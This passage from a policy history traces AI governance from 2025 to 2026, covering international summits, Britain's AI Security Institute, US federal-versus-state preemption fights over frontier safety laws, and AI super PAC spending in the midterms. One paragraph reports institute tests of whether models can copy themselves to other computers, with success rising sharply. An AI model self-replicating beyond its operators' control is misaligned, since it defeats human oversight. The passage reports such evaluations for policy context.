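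The British government said it agreed with much of the statement but wanted more "practical clarity" on global governance and more attention to national security. Twycross (2025), a minister in the House of Lords, gave the same explanation in a letter five months later. The Law Gazette inferred that Britain had refused to sign because the text was too weak, the opposite of the American reason. Downing Street denied following the Americans and pointed out that Britain had signed other agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

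The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported mixed reactions in Britain. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact thought the refusal put the country's credibility on safe AI at risk. The trade body UKAI welcomed it, partly because British companies could keep working closely with American ones. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, found it hard to tell what the government objected to in the declaration.

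Britain's later conduct makes its explanation less convincing. In February 2026, Britain and the United States both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which contains even less on national security and global governance. Britain may have changed its standards in a year, or it may not have wanted to sign the earlier declaration because Washington had rejected it, but there is no public evidence that settles the question.

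### Britain's institute becomes a security institute

Three days after the Paris refusals, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a House of Commons committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

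The main loss was research on social harms. The institute's founding plan had included AI's effects on society, but the government now said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", as GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* reported. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, and a partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced the new name together with an agreement to use AI for economic growth with Anthropic, whose models the government was also testing for danger.

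Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start (UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*). They were largely right about its work on catastrophic risk. On 24 February, in a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), Kyle cited the warning in Bengio's report that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He called the institute critical to dealing with these risks.

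The institute's later work under its new name supports this. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. That December, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* included results from tests of whether models could carry out the steps needed to copy themselves to other computers, one of the dangers that altruists worried about. The models' success rate on these tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

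The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) objected to the new ties with the armed forces, arguing that security weaknesses make frontier models risky for military use. People who study discrimination by AI had the strongest grounds for complaint, because the institute had dropped their subject. Altruists lost little of the work they cared about most, but they now depended on ministers who valued it for national defence.

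The AI Security Institute has since become part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Its stated mission, to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", would also fit its former name, the AI Safety Institute.

The international network of institutes changed in a similar way. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) recorded leaders' agreement to link their institutes' research. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The new name probably made it easier for the American institute to stay, since the Trump administration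 had already removed "safety" from the institute's name.

### Europe drops one law and delays another

On the day Vance spoke in Paris, the European Commission adopted a work programme that included a plan to withdraw the AI Liability Directive. It had proposed the law in 2022 to help people sue over harm from AI. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had led to the harmful output. The Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement on the law. It must have prepared the programme before the speech, although the timing invited suspicion that it was giving in to the United States.

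The EU then postponed part of its AI Act through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026. The National Law Review reported that month that the amendment delayed the duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment left in place the duties for developers of general-purpose models, including the tests for systemic risk.

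Europe's retreat differed from the summits'. Defenders of the summits' new agenda said governments should focus more on AI's present effects and less on hypothetical catastrophes. The EU instead delayed its high-risk rules, which cover present uses, and kept its systemic-risk rules, which cover the most powerful models. The simplest explanation is cost, because the high-risk rules affect thousands of ordinary businesses and the systemic-risk rules affect only a handful of very large developers.

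### New Delhi

The fourth summit was the largest, with hundreds of thousands of visitors over six days. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, wrote that it was as much a trade fair as a diplomatic meeting. Official sources call the resulting text the AI Impact Summit Declaration or the *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (Vikaspedia, 2026). The list published by the AI Impact Summit (2026) has 87 countries, the EU and a United Nations agricultural fund, though other published totals are slightly higher.

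| Text | Countries, besides the EU | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, leaders | 10 | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Seoul, ministers | 27 | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris | 60 | Refused | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi | 87 | Signed | Signed | Signed |

The signatories supported wider access to computing resources, AI for science, retraining for workers and more efficient use of energy, but committed themselves to almost nothing. They "take note" of a charter on spreading AI and of several shared platforms, and describe nearly all of these as voluntary. This helps explain how the United States could sign even though the White House official Michael Kratsios said during the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

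AI companies also made new promises, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They agreed to share evidence on how people use AI at work and to help test models in more languages and cultures, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). The Asia Group's *India’s AI Trajectory* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon among the participants. All six had made the Seoul promises. The new commitments did not mention the Seoul promises, but nobody cancelled those.

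The word counts below show a clear difference from Seoul. They cover the body of each official text, including the names of organisations and events but not titles, headings or signatories. The Seoul ministers' statement is about twice as long as either of the others.

| Word | Seoul, leaders | Seoul, ministers | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 8 | 20 | 0 |
| Risk or risks | 4 | 22 | 0 |
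| Innovation | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Access or accessible | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Voluntary | 0 | 0 | 10 |

In New Delhi, governments stopped talking about risk and talked more about access than they had in Seoul, but they did not talk more about innovation. They came closest to addressing safety in a short section on "secure, trustworthy and robust AI", where they recognised the importance of security and industry-led measures.

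### A wider agenda or a retreat

There is a good case for the change. Ten rich countries and the EU had written the leaders' declaration in Seoul, and most countries have never had a frontier AI company to regulate. A government whose citizens lack electricity, computing power or a model that understands their language may reasonably care more about access than about a danger it cannot prevent. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing company, told Perrigo that she liked a summit where it was "credible to talk about happiness, welfare, and flourishing". *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), an article from Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, welcomed the shift from "theoretical hazards".

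Some of the new work could also improve safety. Safeguards tested in English may fail in Hindi or Swahili, so testing in more languages could reveal dangers that developers would otherwise miss. The ministers in Seoul had already asked for tests that took account of language and culture.

But they had put that request in the same document as their warnings about biological weapons and models that escape control, so poorer countries' concerns could have been added without deleting the others. The declaration that governments made in New Delhi does not mention discrimination, fraud, disinformation or job losses, so it did not replace distant dangers with present ones either. Mishi Choudhary, a technology lawyer, said at the summit that she was "still waiting for discussions on job eliminations".

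Meanwhile, the heads of the leading companies were predicting faster progress. Sam Altman said in New Delhi that early forms of superintelligence might be a couple of years away. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work, could arrive within five years. These forecasts, made at the same event, fit poorly with the idea that governments dropped catastrophic risk because it looked more remote.

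The summits retreated on catastrophic risk, but altruists lost less than the word count suggests. The Seoul declarations were not binding, and most of their signatories could not have affected how companies build frontier models. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, observed that almost all of that work happens in the United States, with a little in China, so other countries cannot force a global agreement. The summits could have mattered most by getting the United States and China to agree on something. Both signed the New Delhi text, the first time both had signed since Bletchley, but it contained nothing about catastrophic risk.

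## The fight over federal override of state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

After Trump revoked Biden's order, state legislatures were the only American bodies writing binding rules for AI developers. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about a hundred AI measures enacted in 38 states during 2025, most of them on narrower subjects such as deepfakes and government use of AI. Effective altruists turned to the states because SB 1047, a frontier safety bill, had passed both chambers of California's legislature.

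Opponents of these bills had to defeat them state by state, every year. Congress could block them all with a single law through preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. A preemptive law can be a ceiling, which bars stricter state rules, or a floor, which allows them. For most of 2025, the White House and its allies in Congress wanted a ceiling with almost no federal rules to replace the state ones.

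### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to Trump's main tax and spending bill. They chose a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by simple majority, while most bills need 60 votes to end debate. Budget bills may contain only measures that affect federal money, so Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on broadband grants. Neither version included federal rules to replace the state ones.

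The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, then said she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no, which would have defeated the bill. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to drop the moratorium. More than 30 California legislators from both parties also objected, according to the California Assembly Democrats' *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California's Role in Responsible AI Innovation* (2025).

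The leading Republican opponents in the Senate were Josh Hawley of Missouri, a longstanding critic of large technology companies, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state has a law protecting musicians against AI copies of their voices. Blackburn agreed with Cruz on a five-year ban that exempted such laws and those on children's safety. She withdrew her support a day later and moved to strike the provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

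The margin of the vote exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium. Even Cruz voted to strike it, because it had already lost and its supporters had nothing to gain by going on record for it. With Democrats united against the moratorium, four Republican votes were enough to remove it. Altruist groups had lobbied against it too, but those four Republicans had other reasons. They spoke about children, artists and the rights of states, and hardly at all about catastrophic risk.

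### How SB 53 came about

California was free to legislate that summer, and Governor Newsom now had a report to build on. It came from a group of experts he had asked for advice on frontier models when he vetoed SB 1047. The group was led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed the bill; Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment.

The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report recommended that developers disclose how they test and secure their models, that the state collect reports of dangerous incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers and encourage outside evaluation. The group thought the amount of computation used in training was a poor test of danger by itself but a usable first filter. It took no position on any bill and did not address liability.

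Senator Scott Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January as a modest bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July he added the group's main ideas on transparency. An early version would have required outside audits from 2030, but he dropped that requirement in September. Anthropic endorsed the bill that month, and Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after his veto.

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
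|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10²⁶ operations that cost over $100 million in computing power | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties fall only on developers with yearly revenue over $500 million |
| Safety plan | Publish one and follow it | Publish one and follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban; publish a report with each new model, including a summary of risk assessments from large developers |
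| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
| Theft of the model | Developer must secure it | Developer must describe its security in the plan |
| Outside audit | Every year | None; the developer says how far it used outside evaluators |
| Incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees generally | New protection mainly for staff who work on serious safety risks |
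| Cloud customers | Cloud companies must identify the largest | No such duty |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for a repeat, after harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation, whether or not anyone is harmed |

SB 53 kept most of the disclosure duties in SB 1047 and dropped nearly everything that could have stopped a release. A company chooses its own limits on risk and may later loosen them if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. But the attorney general can seek a fine as soon as a company breaks its published plan or makes a false statement about its risks, whereas SB 1047 would usually have required harm or an imminent threat first. SB 53 also added a requirement that large developers regularly send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from models they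 use internally, including models not yet released to customers.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

While legislators were debating SB 53, OpenAI was demanding documents from some of its critics. Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047, was by then general counsel of Encode (formerly Encode Justice). He wrote on X in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had brought a subpoena to his home that August. OpenAI wanted his private communications with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, including messages about SB 53. OpenAI also subpoenaed at least six other nonprofits, including The Midas Project.

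Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the demands arose from Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's restructuring. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, and Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding or coordinating with the groups that opposed it. He also said the company had not opposed SB 53 and had only asked that it fit with other standards. Calvin denied that Musk funded Encode.

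Kwon's account explains why OpenAI asked about Musk, and courts often allow such questions. It explains less convincingly why a case about corporate structure required messages about a state safety bill. No public evidence shows that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone, but a subpoena is a far greater burden for a nonprofit with a handful of staff than for OpenAI. The subpoena did not stop SB 53, which passed a few weeks later.

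### The defence bill and the December order

House Republican leaders tried again to override state AI laws in November 2025. They were considering adding the measure to the National Defense Authorization Act, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025). Congress passes this defence bill every year, so it is a convenient place for measures that might fail alone. Trump backed the attempt the next day, writing that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", according to *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026).

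According to a news report reposted by the blog Spiegelstuff as *States fight Trump's AI push* (2025), the same Republicans (Hawley, Greene and Sanders) objected. In a 26 November letter released by the Office of Rep. Doris Matsui (2025), a California Democrat, members of Congress opposed both the plan to put preemption in the defence bill and a proposed executive order. The final defence bill left preemption out.

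Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes its two main measures against state AI laws. The attorney general had to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging those laws, and states with "onerous" AI laws would lose access to broadband money they had not needed for building networks. The order also asked officials to draft a bill for Congress, this time with exemptions for child safety and a state's own use of AI, evidently because Trump's advisers had learned from Blackburn's revolt.

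The order could not cancel a state law by itself. The task force would have to persuade judges that a state law violated the Constitution or conflicted with existing federal law, and no federal statute covered frontier AI. One possible argument is that states may not unduly burden commerce between states. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in 2023, when it upheld a California law on pork that mostly came from farms in other states. The threat of a lawsuit can still work if legislators would rather change a bill than pay to defend it. *Matsui Statement on Trump’s AI Executive Order* (2025), from the Office of Rep. Doris Matsui, called the funding condition "illegal federal coercion".

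On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress its legislative framework, which changed no law by itself, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026). The framework asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon", and from penalising developers when other people use their models unlawfully. The second request conflicts directly with the altruists' case for regulation, because it would stop states from penalising a developer whose model helped a terrorist. The White House would have let states enforce general child-protection laws, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, which also covered a related push by Blackburn, who had opposed the moratorium but not every national standard.

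### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its own frontier safety bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Its sponsors were Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, whose later run for Congress drew heavy spending from the AI industry. The bill resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53. It barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

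Governor Kathy Hochul would not sign that version. New York governors can negotiate changes to a bill after it passes, then sign it on the understanding that legislators will amend it the following year. Hochul used this process to replace most of the RAISE Act with language close to SB 53. The changes removed the ban on deployment and cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is stricter than California's usual 15 days, and created an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers. Hochul signed the bill just over a week after Trump's order, despite the threat of lawsuits.

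The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared state bills in *Toward a Federal Framework*. It found that the most demanding proposals had failed and that more modest ones, close to what companies already did, had become law. Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to the Massachusetts congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*. Wiener had removed a similar requirement from SB 53 the year before.

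### Colorado gives way

The Trump administration got more of what it wanted in Colorado, whose 2024 AI Act dealt with discrimination and had little to do with catastrophic risk. The act required companies that built or used AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care against unfair treatment and to assess their systems for it. Governor Jared Polis had signed it despite public reservations, and legislators had already postponed it once, in August 2025.

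Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both challenged Colorado's AI law in court in 2026. On 14 May, before any judge had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements", Broadband Breakfast reported. The lawsuits probably added urgency, but they weren't the only cause, because Colorado's governor and businesses had wanted a weaker law for two years.

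On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the proposal, a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Colorado had replaced that law by then. EPIC answered that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement gives an agency's view of the law, and a court would be free to disagree.

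None of this slowed the states much. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) found that the number of AI bills was still increasing, with sponsors in both parties, and concluded that only Congress could fully stop them.

### The Obernolte-Trahan bill

The first serious attempt to pair preemption with federal safety duties came from the House. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had led the push for preemption there, spent months looking for a Democratic partner and found one in Trahan, who had opposed earlier attempts at preemption. On 21 May 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups urged her to reject any deal, in a letter published by the Tech Oversight Project (2026).

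The two released a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on 4 June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. In return, it would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) advised that this wording could preempt the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois.

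By then at least part of the industry was also offering to accept rules. A day before the draft appeared, a frontier developer proposed that Congress copy the three states' laws into federal law and then preempt the states, an approach that the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls "reverse federalism." A year earlier, the moratorium's supporters had offered nothing in exchange for preemption. This changed because companies now had duties under state laws and wanted those duties to be uniform.

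Trahan still lost allies over the draft. More than 200 state legislators, 104 of them Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove the preemption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that a leading House Democrat had undercut the plan. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, thought the draft was the best federal framework so far but would do more harm than good as written because its preemption was too broad.

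The sponsors spent seven weeks revising it. On 23 July they introduced the frontier model provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out. Its duties increase with a developer's size:

- Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents.
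- A company with revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending in three years must also publish and follow a safety framework, and have an outside auditor check every year that it does.
- A company with revenue over $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending must also hire a federally licensed verification organisation, which can inspect unredacted records at any time and judge whether the company controls catastrophic risk well enough.

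The proposal, from a Republican and a Democrat, would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable on a new finding, and the company could challenge either in court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. This was more federal control over frontier developers than effective altruists had obtained at the height of their influence. Biden's 2023 order gave officials no such power over a model, and SB 53 doesn't either.

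| Version | State rules it would block | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| June draft | Laws specifically regulating the development of AI models | Three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | No end date |
| Trahan's proposal, November | Only rules less protective than the federal ones | Not yet settled |

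The July bill blocked far fewer kinds of law than the June draft, but it blocked them permanently. Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as its targets, although the bill's ban on "new" obligations might suggest that existing laws would survive. The consumer group Public Knowledge supported the revised bill, according to Capitol Releases, a site that republishes congressional statements. In a statement on the same site, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date but wanted state laws to remain until their federal replacements were ready.

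On 19 November, after the midterm elections, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which federal rules would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. Less than six months earlier, she had backed a three-year ceiling.

### Is one rule better than many?

The case for a single national rule is strong for frontier models. A company trains one model and sells it everywhere, so California's rules in effect apply to people in the other 49 states, who did not elect its legislature. If several states require nearly the same report with different definitions and deadlines, engineers spend time on paperwork that makes nobody safer. National security agencies also know things about weapons and foreign hackers that a state emergency office does not. If a model were about to cause a catastrophe, only the federal government could order a nationwide halt. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce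 Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents the bill as this kind of national framework.

Supporters of preemption also make an economic case. S&P Global (2025) cites an estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, that a ten-year pause on state AI laws would save the federal government $600 billion between 2026 and 2035. The estimate assumes a pause on state AI rules of every kind, so it gives almost no information about the effect of SB 53, which requires a few very large companies to publish documents that most of them already wrote. Businesses that use AI for hiring, lending or health care have a better complaint about conflicting state rules, but a frontier safety law would not solve their problem.

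However, states have passed frontier AI laws while Congress has passed none. State legislators can also learn from one another, as Illinois did when it required the audits that California had dropped. Trahan argues that the warnings about losing to China were wrong, because SB 53 has been in force since January and California is still home to many of the leading companies. This is a fair defence of SB 53, but SB 53 is a light law, and eleven months under it can't show how a much stricter law would affect those companies.

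For anyone who wants AI rules to last, the best argument for state laws is that repealing one leaves the others in force. Suppose each of three states has a one in ten chance every year of repealing its law. After ten years, any one law has a 65% chance of being gone, but if the states decide independently, the chance that all three are gone is 28%. A single federal law with the same yearly risk would have a 65% chance of being gone, and if it had barred states from setting stricter rules, there would be no state laws to fall back on. Repealing a federal statute is harder than this example assumes, but an administration that dislikes one can stop enforcing it.

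In June, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) addressed the last point by proposing that state attorneys general be allowed to enforce the federal rules, so that Washington would not be "a single point of failure". This would help if federal officials neglected the law, but not if Congress weakened it or a court struck it down. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, pointed out that the July bill did not tie preemption to the federal duties. A court could therefore strike down the transparency rules and leave the ban on state rules in place. Carson raised a more immediate objection in a statement on the website of his organisation, ARI. He said the market for outside verification would take years to build, while state laws would lose force at once.

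Nearly all the advantages of a national law come from the powers it creates. A commerce secretary could suspend a dangerous model, and licensed inspectors could read a company's records, whether or not California also had a law. The ceiling on state laws is mainly a concession to win industry and Republican support. It might be worth accepting in exchange for emergency powers and compulsory verification, but the 2025 moratorium offered nothing in return.

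### Where the contest stands in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed it still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), eleven other AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

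Democrats will then control both chambers. Trahan is rewriting her bill to place outside evaluators permanently in the largest laboratories, require companies to report near misses, and let the government order specific corrections or pause a model when a developer fails to control catastrophic risk. Her bill will compete with proposals from other Democrats. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic AI risks, and a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

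Trump can veto whatever Democrats pass, and overriding him would take two thirds of each chamber, which they cannot reach without many Republican votes. A Democratic Congress is unlikely to send him a bare ceiling on state laws, and he has asked for a single national standard, which a floor would not provide. Unless one side gives way, the most likely result is no federal preemption statute before 2029.

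By late November, the Justice Department's task force had not won a ruling against a state AI law, and the FTC's statement was still a proposal. States have continued to regulate AI. California's SB 53 is nearing the end of its first year in force, and the state is preparing to certify independent evaluators. New York's governor wants to build on the RAISE Act before it takes effect.

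## Campaign money and voters in the 2026 midterm elections

On 3 November 2026, Americans elected the Congress that will next take up preemption. Both sides of the preemption debate had spent heavily on the election, mostly through super PACs. These political committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate spending with them.

### The Fairshake model

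AI investors copied their method from the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC, Fairshake, spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes how crypto companies built up a very large fund, used it to punish candidates who favoured regulation the industry disliked, and gave money to allies and possible allies in both parties. When Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat in 2024, Fairshake announced that he would be leaving "thanks to our efforts" (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*).

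The purpose of the spending was to frighten other politicians. Voters did not need to care about cryptocurrency, because the advertisements could attack a candidate on any subject. Defeating one or two well-known opponents was enough for the rest to notice. The method depends on fear, so it works less well if a target wins anyway or if a rival fund promises to defend the next target.

### Leading the Future and Public First

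Leading the Future, the first large AI super PAC, launched in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Its largest donors include Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife, Anna. It has an arm for Democrats called Think Big, an arm for Republicans called American Mission, and a nonprofit called Build American AI. A spokesperson told The New Republic that "any claim that we oppose regulation is flat wrong" (*The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*).

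Published totals for the network differ by a factor of more than two. In January 2026 it announced that it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reported $50.8 million, based on that month's filings with the Federal Election Commission. NOTUS reported that the larger total included nonprofit advocacy groups, which do not have to name their donors. The filings cover only the super PACs, so outsiders cannot check the other $74 million or so. Some of it may have been promised but not yet paid. Andreessen and Horowitz had each given $12.5 million by January and $25 million by November.

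The gap between the money announced and the money reported in filings lasted into the spring and summer. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that the network claimed more than $140 million. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) cited a June tally of federal filings by OpenSecrets that came to just over $75 million. The announced figure may have mattered more than the real one, since a threat works if politicians believe it. Leading the Future spent about $8.1 million against one New York candidate in 2026. At that price, $125 million would pay for about 15 such campaigns, but any of the 535 members of Congress could worry about being the next target.

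Two former congressmen, Brad Carson, a Democrat who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First a few months later to counter it. Their nonprofit, Public First Action, works with three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, Defending Our Values for Republicans, and the bipartisan Public First PAC. At the end of June, the nonprofit said it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

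Public First Action's priorities, which are close to those of many altruists, include transparency from frontier developers, controls on chip exports, rules aimed at biological weapons and cyberattacks, and no preemption unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. Carson told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Newsday, that the group had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations before Anthropic donated. He did not name them, so the public cannot tell how much came from altruist foundations.

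### Anthropic's gifts

Anthropic (2026) gave Public First Action $20 million in February, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy. Journalists assumed that the money would pay for campaign advertising. In April, Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* revealed that the company had forbidden that use. Anthropic disclosed the condition only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law barring government contractors from making political contributions. In July, Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million and stated that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any federal, state or local candidate.

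The gifts could still help the group's election work indirectly. Nonprofits of this kind must usually keep campaigning below half of their spending, so spending $20 million on public education lets the group spend almost $20 million from other donors on campaigns. It can also be hard to distinguish education from campaigning. Public First Action ran an advertisement telling voters that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking them to call him. The advertisement may not count as campaigning because it did not tell anyone how to vote.

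Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own to Public First PAC. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

Groups favouring AI safety rules had spent almost $28 million, compared with $22 million by industry groups such as Leading the Future, according to a count by the publication Transformer cited in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). About two thirds of the safety groups' total went into one House primary. In April, less than three months earlier, Transformer had suggested that the safety side might be a "paper tiger" without Anthropic's money.

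### The primary in New York's 12th District

Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, was running for an open, safely Democratic seat in Manhattan, so the primary on 23 June would in effect decide the race. Leading the Future chose him as its main target. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, urged readers to back him because he had spent political capital on AI safety "even when it wasn’t politically salient".

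One of the network's advertisements attacked Bores over his work for Palantir, a data company that helped the first Trump administration with immigration enforcement. Bores said he had quit over the company's immigration work, and he sent Leading the Future a cease-and-desist letter. Josh Vlasto, who helps run the group, defended the advertisement in *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026), saying that in a Democratic primary "that’s going to be a potent issue". One of the group's donors, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded Palantir.

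The network used the same approach to support candidates it favored. In Texas, it spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that praised the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior" and did not explicitly mention AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Gober won his party's nomination.

Once safety groups began spending in support of Bores, his opponents could attack him for that support too. Think Big claimed that corporate interests had "bought and sold" him. *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway’s ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist debated* (Izaguirre, 2026) describes a debate in which his rival Micah Lasher brought up the money from Anthropic and from Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, called Bores's plans "a dream come true" for technology companies. Bores's supporters answered with an advertisement in which a robotic voice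 introduced itself as an AI super PAC that Trump's donors had built to destroy Bores. Three of the five commercials in the debate's first break were about Bores.

Estimates of the spending vary. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* gives one of the lower totals for Bores, and Leading the Future gave the highest.

| Count | For Bores | Against Bores | Groups counted |
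|---|---|---|---|
| NOTUS | about $13m | about $8m | The two main networks |
| Stan | about $15m | over $8.1m | The two main networks |
| Sledge | $21.3m for and against together | | The two main networks |
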